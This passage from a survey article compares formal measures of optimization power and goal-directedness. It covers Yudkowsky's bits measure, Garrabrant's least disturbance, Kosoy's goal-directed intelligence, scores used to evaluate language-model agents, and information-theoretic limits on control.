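3. Adding a constant to all utilities doesn't change the score.
4. An action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores zero.
5. An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. If chance decides between two results, the score is the average of the scores for those results, weighted by their probabilities.

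They also wanted the measure to be interesting, meaning that it should offer something expected utility doesn't. They proved that a measure meeting the six requirements can offer little beyond expected utility.

The averaging rule means that every outcome has a score of its own, and that an action's score is the average over the outcomes it might produce. These outcome scores behave just like utilities. Since higher expected utility always means a higher score, they rank all gambles in the same order as the original utility function. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, two utility functions that do this can differ only in their unit and their zero point. The fourth requirement sets the zero point at the baseline. That leaves

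OP = (expected utility achieved − baseline expected utility) / s

where s is a positive number that sets the unit. It can depend on the baseline and the utility function, and it has to double when the utilities double. A commenter on the earlier post had already recommended giving up on bits and using a formula that is linear in utility. The theorem shows that anyone who accepts all six requirements has to do so.

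The two writers called this only moderately strong evidence that no interesting measure exists, because a clever choice of s might still produce one. The simple choices of s have drawbacks. If s is the gap between the best and worst utilities, a terrible outcome shrinks every score even if it is impossible. If s is the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, much as in AlexMennen's proposal, impossible outcomes have no effect, but the formula fails when the baseline gives one outcome probability 1, because the standard deviation is then zero.

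The requirements also need an exception for someone who is indifferent between all outcomes. Multiplying any utility function by smaller and smaller positive numbers can't change the score, but in the limit every outcome is worth zero and the score has to be zero. Without the exception, the first requirement would therefore make every score zero.

Yudkowsky's score, averaged over the outcomes an action might produce, meets the second, third and sixth requirements and fails the others. It fails continuity because it jumps when two outcomes tie in utility. If the utility of X5 rises gradually until it equals that of X6, the score of X6 suddenly drops from 2 bits to 1.42.

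The measure can also favour the worse of two actions. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that is certain to reach the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives an even chance of the best or the worst outcome has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits.

The measure also isn't zero when nothing is optimizing, as the 1.09-bit average for a random state showed. Subtracting 1.09 from every score would fix that case but not others like it. With utilities from 0 to 7, an even gamble between X0 and X7 and an even gamble between X3 and X4 both have the same expected utility as the baseline, but the first scores 1.5 bits and the second 0.84 bits.

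One commenter doubted that the fourth and fifth requirements were reasonable. Suppose someone wants to maximize income, and a menial job pays more than getting away with an armed robbery. The commenter saw no reason to assume that the robbery takes less optimization power. The reply was that a measure could reasonably track how hard a result is to achieve, but that people may want to give credit only for useful optimization. Yudkowsky's score also ranks the higher income above the lower one, so it doesn't favour the robbery.

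### Garrabrant's least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI safety, suggested a measure that drops the averaging rule. He defines disturbance as how far an action shifts the probabilities away from the baseline, for better or worse. The amount of optimization is the least disturbance that would achieve at least as much expected utility as the action does. An action that only swaps equally good outcomes scores zero, however much it disturbs the world. If the action lowers expected utility, the score is negative, and its size is the least disturbance needed to restore expected utility to at least the baseline level.

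mattmacdermott and Alexander used KL divergence to measure disturbance. It isn't symmetric, so the direction matters. For improvements, their formula weights the terms by the baseline B and compares it with an alternative distribution Q:

disturbance = sum over outcomes of B(x) · log₂(B(x) / Q(x))

Suppose a good and a bad outcome are equally likely, and an action raises the chance of the good one to 90%. No distribution closer to the baseline does as well, so Q is the 90–10 distribution itself. The score is ½ log₂(0.5/0.9) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.1), which is 0.74 bits. Swapping the baseline and Q, so that the average is weighted by Q, gives 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits.

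| Chance of the good outcome | Yudkowsky's score, averaged | Least disturbance, as posted | Least disturbance, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the baseline) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.92 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite | 1 |

The reversed direction looks like the better choice. When the best outcome is guaranteed, it gives the same score as Yudkowsky's formula, while the posted direction gives an infinite score unless the baseline already guaranteed that outcome.

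Garrabrant's measure takes account of how much better X7 is in Armstrong's example. When X7 is worth ten trillion, the coin flip between X7 and X4 scores 0.46 bits in the posted version, because it raises the chance of X7 from an eighth to a half. Reaching X6 for certain scores −0.19 bits, because it gives up the one-in-eight chance of X7.

Single outcomes no longer have scores under this measure. Suppose someone flips a fair coin to decide whether to take an action that raises the chance of the good outcome from 50% to 90%. The overall chance is then 70%, which scores 0.13 bits in the posted version, although the average of the scores for 50% and 90% is 0.37. mattmacdermott and Alexander compared this to having a notion of entropy without a notion of how much information each event carries. To work out how many bits went into a Toyota Corolla, one would need to know the probabilities of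 everything its makers might have produced, and not just look at the finished car. One would also need a baseline, which is as hard to choose here as it is for Yudkowsky's score.

### Does optimization need utilities at all?

By 2023 Altair had come to think that the measure doesn't take account of how much better one outcome is than another. In *Draft* (2023), an unfinished introduction to optimization, Altair wrote that the ordering a system moves up is "emphatically not a utility function", and measured the movement by the difference between the scores of two states. Moving from X4 to X6 is 1 bit of optimization, staying in the same state is zero, and moving down the ordering is negative. Using differences makes the nonzero score of an average state much less of a problem. Altair compared the score of a single state to voltage, which is meaningful only as a difference between two points.

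In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair said that utilities are for agents, which have to choose between gambles. Suppose there are five states, from A (worst) to E (best), and an agent in state C can choose between two actions. One gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and the other gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. To choose, the agent needs to know how much better E is than D. Altair said that natural selection doesn't make such choices, since it just produces random mutations, some of which die out. Altair said the same of gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeated small adjustments that reduce an error. A commenter objected that gradient descent is itself a local form of utility minimization.

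A reply from the 2024 AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people new to the field, argued that comparing optimizers requires utilities as well as a ranking of outcomes. Suppose one system reaches the best state half the time and the third-best otherwise, while another reaches the second-best state 99% of the time and the fourth-best otherwise. The ranking alone doesn't show which is the stronger optimizer. With eight equally likely states, averaging Yudkowsky's scores gives 2.21 bits to the first system and 1.99 to the second. But averaging treats the bits as utilities, so it assumes, without support from the ranking, that moving from the second-best state to the best is worth 1 unit and moving from the third-best to the second-best is worth only 0.58.

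The reply described the same difficulty with whole trajectories, the sequences of states that systems pass through. Suppose one system stays in X5 for five days while another goes through X2, X7, X7, X6 and X4. The first ends in a better state and has a better worst day, but the second has a better best day and a better median day. A ranking is enough to make all of these comparisons, but it gives no reason to prefer any of them, and it can't be used to calculate an average. One could require that a system never move down the ordering, but that would exclude any system that accepts a temporary loss for a later gain.

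A defender of the ordering can answer that only the final state counts. If an agent cares about having seen something happen, its memory of the event is part of the final state and can affect where that state ranks. This answer requires choosing a final moment, but many processes have no natural end. *Order-theoretic optimization*, an undated and unsigned page, defends the ordering because theorems with fewer assumptions apply to more systems, but acknowledges that an ordering shows only whether a trajectory is going up. Comparing how strongly two trajectories are optimizing would typically require a probability measure or even a utility function.

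## Can counting bits identify an agent?

Any event gets a high score if someone chooses the goal afterwards to fit it. Thirty flips of a fair coin produce one of 2^30 equally likely sequences, so a mind that wanted exactly the sequence that came up would have exerted 30 bits of optimization power. Nobody would believe in such a mind, but the formula can't rule it out, just as it couldn't rule out the photon maximizer. Demski objected that choosing a baseline may require having already identified the agent, and choosing a goal raises the same problem.

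### Goals that shorten the description

*Measuring Optimization Power* raises the coin problem itself and answers it with a rule about message length. Suppose one person describes some events to another in a message. Ascribing a goal to a mind is worthwhile only if it saves more bits in the rest of the message than it takes to state the goal and the mind's power. Reporting 30 random flips directly takes 30 bits. Naming the sequence as somebody's goal also takes 30 bits, and the message has to mention the mind as well, so it is slightly longer.

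Yudkowsky also required that there be no better description that leaves out the goal. A coin that always lands heads passes the message-length test, because "it wants heads" is short and predicts every flip. But "it always lands heads" predicts the same flips without assuming a mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system by ascribing goals and beliefs to it instead of modelling its mechanism. Yudkowsky's two conditions are meant to determine when to take that stance.

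A system is better described by its goal when disturbing it makes its steps unpredictable but not its end point, as when a closed road forces a driver to take another route to the airport. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this depends on the observer, since a mind that could model a human brain as a machine might never need to mention what the human wants.

Even with a reasonable goal, the number of bits doesn't measure how strong the evidence for an optimizer is, which was the commenter's point about p-values. If outcomes vary continuously, the chance of scoring between 10 and 11 bits without an optimizer is 1/1,024 − 1/2,048, or 1 in 2,048. Suppose an optimizer would be equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100 bits. Its chance of scoring between 10 and 11 is then 1 in 100, so a score in that range favours an optimizer by about 20 to 1, far less than the 1,024 to 1 that 10 bits might suggest.

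### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy used the idea of a goal as an efficient description to define goal-directedness for policies, which are rules that give an agent's action for every history of observations and actions. Every policy is optimal for some utility function and some prior (initial beliefs about how the environment works), because someone can always invent a utility function that rewards exactly what the policy does, or a prior on which any other behaviour leads to disaster. Being optimal in this sense therefore can't distinguish goal-directed policies from others.

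Kosoy therefore charges for both. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is some utility function U and some prior ζ for which every policy π′ that does at least as well satisfies

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ) + g

Here C is complexity in bits. D(ζ) is the KL divergence between a standard prior, which favours simple environments, and ζ, so it measures how unusual the beliefs in ζ are. If the utility function has a complexity of 100 bits, D(ζ) is 50 bits, and the simplest policy that does as well has a complexity of 400 bits, then g is 250 bits.

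A contrived utility function gains nothing under this rule. To reward only what the policy does, it has to contain a description of the policy, so its own description is about as long as the policy's. Since the policy is one of those that do at least as well, nothing is left over for g. Encoding the policy in the prior also fails, because it increases D(ζ).

A commenter objected that any policy can be rewritten as maximizing a reward, with only a small overhead. Kosoy replied that a small overhead isn't good enough, because a high g requires a goal much simpler than the policy.

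The definition also handles the coin that always lands heads. If a machine with ten thousand parts always presses the same button, and a 10-bit policy that just presses the button does equally well, the machine's g can't exceed 10 bits.

C can include more than the length of a program. Kosoy adds the memory and the logarithm of the time needed to prepare the policy and to run it, each multiplied by an adjustable weight. Because time enters as a logarithm, a brute-force search over n bits adds roughly as much to C as writing n bits into the program. This helps with a problem in baselines that favour simple outcomes, under which hard answers count as simple because a short program can find them by exhaustive search.

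Kosoy originally thought that the definition had to account for these computing resources, because "the best policy for U and ζ" is always a short description of the best policy. Kosoy later withdrew this claim because the standard prior can be uncomputable, so the short description may not correspond to any program that produces the policy's actions.

With the utility function and the prior fixed, g is essentially Yudkowsky's measure applied to policies. Policies replace outcomes, and each policy has a baseline weight of 2^(−C). The simplest policies that do well enough make up most of the total weight. If one has C = 400 bits and two have C = 401, their weights add up to 2^(−399), so the score is 399 bits. Subtracting the 150 bits for the goal and the prior leaves 249, almost the same as the 250 that Kosoy's definition gives.

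### Comparison with Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed another measure of intelligence, the average reward a policy earns over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. How simple an environment is depends on the reference machine, in effect the programming language used to describe the environment.

Kosoy pointed out that the choice of reference machine can change the results completely. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, but on some machines it always takes the same action because it treats any other action as too likely to lead to an inescapable hell. By contrast, changing the machine shifts g only by a bounded amount, and an infinite g stays infinite. The bound may exceed the g of a simple system, so this advantage matters mainly for very capable systems.

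Legg and Hutter's measure also fixes reward as the goal in advance. A policy that is very good at making paperclips scores badly if the environments reward something else, whereas g allows any goal that adds more to the score than its complexity subtracts.

Kosoy left several claims as conjectures. One is that chance rarely produces intelligence. If a random process generates policies, their average g should be at most proportional to the complexity of the process. Another is that a policy with a high enough g has a well-defined goal. If two different pairs of goal and prior both give the policy a high g, the best behaviour for one should be nearly the best for the other. Otherwise, a high g could show that a policy has a goal without showing which one. Kosoy later said that the formal version of this second conjecture was probably false, although another version might work. Kosoy also left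 open how much computation it would take to evaluate g.

### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett's idea, but it defines a score that a computer can calculate for small problems. Given a utility function, the method finds the most random policy that reaches each achievable level of expected utility. Each of these policies is the prediction for an agent at that level of competence. For a single decision, the predicted probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β is zero for an agent that acts at random and grows with competence.

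The score measures how much better the best of these predictions does than a uniform guess. It is the average log probability that the best prediction gave to the system's actual actions, minus the same average for the uniform guess.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. It scores 0.28 bits, or 0.19 in the paper's natural logarithms. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 1 bit, which is also what Yudkowsky's measure gives for a one-in-two outcome. The reversed version of Garrabrant's least disturbance also gives 0.28 bits for an action that raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 80%. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 1 bit too, because the goal predicts its behaviour just as well with the sign flipped.

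This method avoids the p-value error because it compares how probable the actual behaviour is under each hypothesis. But it doesn't penalize complicated goals, and any fixed sequence of actions perfectly fits the goal of taking those actions. MacDermott and colleagues prevent this by restricting what the goal can refer to, allowing, for instance, the cheese but not the mouse's steps. The result then depends heavily on the choice of variables. The researchers note that scoring a language model on goals about its own text would not be very informative.

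The uniform comparison also makes the always-heads coin count as an agent again. If a gambler wins whenever the coin lands heads, the coin scores a full bit per flip for the goal of making the gambler win. The formula does not compare that goal with the simpler explanation that the coin always lands heads.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. They scored optimal policies for goals covering one to four squares, first using the actual reward and then using a neural network to search for the goal that best predicted the behaviour.

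| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Score for the goal found by search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The scores are in natural-log units, each worth 1.44 bits. A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying, although the score rises slightly from three squares to four. The search does better with large goals because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal predicts this more precisely. The search guarantees only a lower bound, which is why it could score below the actual reward in the first row.

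Their other experiment mixed random moves into the policy. With 10% random moves, the actual reward scored only 2.4, while a goal found by the search scored 26.1. A likely reason is that the formula assumes serious mistakes are much rarer than minor ones, but these policies moved at random just as often beside the cliff as elsewhere. The score can therefore be very low for a system that is plainly pursuing the goal but makes careless errors.

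Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argued in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such score can be objective. One of their less damaging examples is a maze with no cheese, where searching for cheese can't be told apart from wandering at random, so every mouse scores zero. That seems acceptable for a score that measures evidence, because the behaviour provides none.

Rajcic and Søgaard's point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and in a simple maze all three goals would lead to the same moves. They also consider two mice that watch each other. Each mouse's best move then depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Yudkowsky had already accepted part of this by making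 the choice of description depend on the observer.

### Separating effort from ability

A low score can mean that a system isn't trying or that it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. Their score is

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

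Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, and the model's abilities would allow 18 cm. If it builds a 17 cm tower, it scores two-thirds, because it gained 2 of the 3 cm that its abilities could add over random choices. A less capable model can still score 1 if it builds the tallest tower its abilities allow.

To estimate the abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested each part of the task separately. For example, the models could measure blocks as often as they liked, but each measurement was noisy. Many models estimated heights well when that was the whole task, but took too few measurements when it was one step in building a tower. The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, and most didn't make full use of their abilities. Prompts urging them to try harder helped only somewhat.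 The result is a ratio instead of a number of bits, and someone has to specify the task, so the method can't be used to discover an unknown goal.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also examined the model's internal activity. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids and trained small classifiers on that activity. The classifiers recovered a rough map of the grid, including approximate positions for the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. A move that is wrong on the real grid may therefore be right on the model's map, but a purely behavioural score would count it as evidence against the model having the goal.

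Behaviour can also suggest goals that nobody assigned. When Arghal and colleagues put a key in a grid with no door, the model still reached its destination 98.9% of the time, but picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Three-quarters of its non-optimal moves were toward the key.

### How much control does an observation give?

Agents usually have to observe the world to steer it. If every bit of control required a bit of observation, a system's effect on the world would show how much it knows. John Wentworth asked whether observing one more bit can ever add more than one bit of optimization.

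Unlike Yudkowsky, Wentworth measured optimization by how many bits someone could learn about an agent's randomly assigned goal from the outcome of its actions. Suppose the outcome is 1 if the agent's action differs from a random bit and 0 if they match. An agent that can't see the bit has no control, because the outcome is a coin flip whatever it does. Seeing the bit lets the agent choose the outcome, so one bit of observation gives it one bit of control.

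Wentworth then found a counterexample to the one-for-one limit, building on suggestions from a commenter, Yair Halberstadt. A random 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million-bit message. If the agent enters the wrong password, the output is zero. An agent that doesn't know the password guesses correctly once in 2^50 tries, which gives it about a billionth of a bit of control on average. An agent that knows the password can send any message, so 50 bits of observation provide about a million bits of control.

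One commenter felt this was a cheat, because the world seldom contains locks that give so much control for so little information. Another participant pointed out that the agent also has to know how the lock works. The rules of such a world can take more bits to write out in full than the agent controls, but regular rules compress into a very short description.

The password example appears to contradict a theorem published in 2000. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that each bit a controller observes can reduce a system's entropy by at most one bit more than is possible without observing:

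entropy reduction ≤ best blind reduction + mutual information

If a system is equally likely to be in state 0 or 1, and a controller can only leave it alone or flip it, a blind policy (one that acts without observing the system) can't reduce the entropy. A controller that sees the state can flip it whenever it is 1, so it always ends at 0. This removes one bit of entropy and uses one bit of mutual information, which is the number of bits that the action reveals about the system's starting state.

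The proof in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* groups starting states by the action the controller takes. Within each group, the controller behaves exactly like a blind policy that always takes that action, so it can't reduce entropy by more than the best blind policy could. Its only other advantage is the grouping itself, which is worth at most the mutual information.

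For this to work, the theorem has to use the best blind reduction over all possible starting distributions, not just the actual one. *Proof Explained*, a forum walk-through of the theorem, gives an example in which the state is a string of five bits. If the action matches the string, the system goes to 00000, and otherwise it goes to one of the other 31 strings at random. Suppose the system starts in one of two equally likely strings. A controller that sees which one it is can remove the single bit of entropy. The best blind policy guesses wrong half the time and raises the entropy by 2.48 bits. If the theorem used that figure, it would wrongly imply that one bit of information can't prevent a rise in entropy. Over all starting distributions, however, the best blind reduction is zero, which a blind policy achieves when the starting string is certain, because it then makes no mistakes.

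The same condition removes the contradiction with the password. Suppose the million-bit channel starts out full of random bits and the correct password lets the agent overwrite them with a fixed message. An agent that knows the password then removes a million bits of entropy. But the theorem also covers a starting distribution in which the password is certain, and there a blind policy can enter it and remove the same million bits. The limit is therefore at least a million bits before observation adds anything. The two measures also differ, because Wentworth counts how many different outcomes the agent could bring about if its goal varied, while entropy reduction measures how predictable the outcome becomes under one policy.

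The theorem can still show that a system is using information if blind policies do badly. *Proof Explained* considers a policy that sees four of the five bits and guesses the last. In a version of the system where a wrong guess leaves the string unchanged, blind policies can remove 1 bit. The guessing policy removes 2.17 bits, so it must have at least 1.17 bits of information, although it has 4. In another version, where wrong guesses scramble the string, blind policies can't remove any. If the last bit always matches the guess, the guessing policy reduces the entropy from 4 bits to zero, and the theorem correctly implies that it has at least 4 bits of information.

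The theorem doesn't refer to a goal, which limits its use for identifying agents. Suppose it rains half the time, and an agent has to go out, taking an umbrella only if it rains. A blind policy of staying at home makes the outcome completely predictable, since the agent always fails. The best blind reduction is therefore as large as it can be, and the theorem shows nothing about an agent that chooses correctly every day.

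*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to more general, convex cost functions. Simply replacing entropy with expected utility doesn't work, because the best blind policy could then start in the most favourable state and take the right action by luck, and no amount of observation would beat it. A 2026 version instead measures the KL divergence between the actual outcomes and a chosen goal distribution, and compares the agent with policies that lack its information in the same environment. In the umbrella case, this version does show that the agent's actions depend on the weather.
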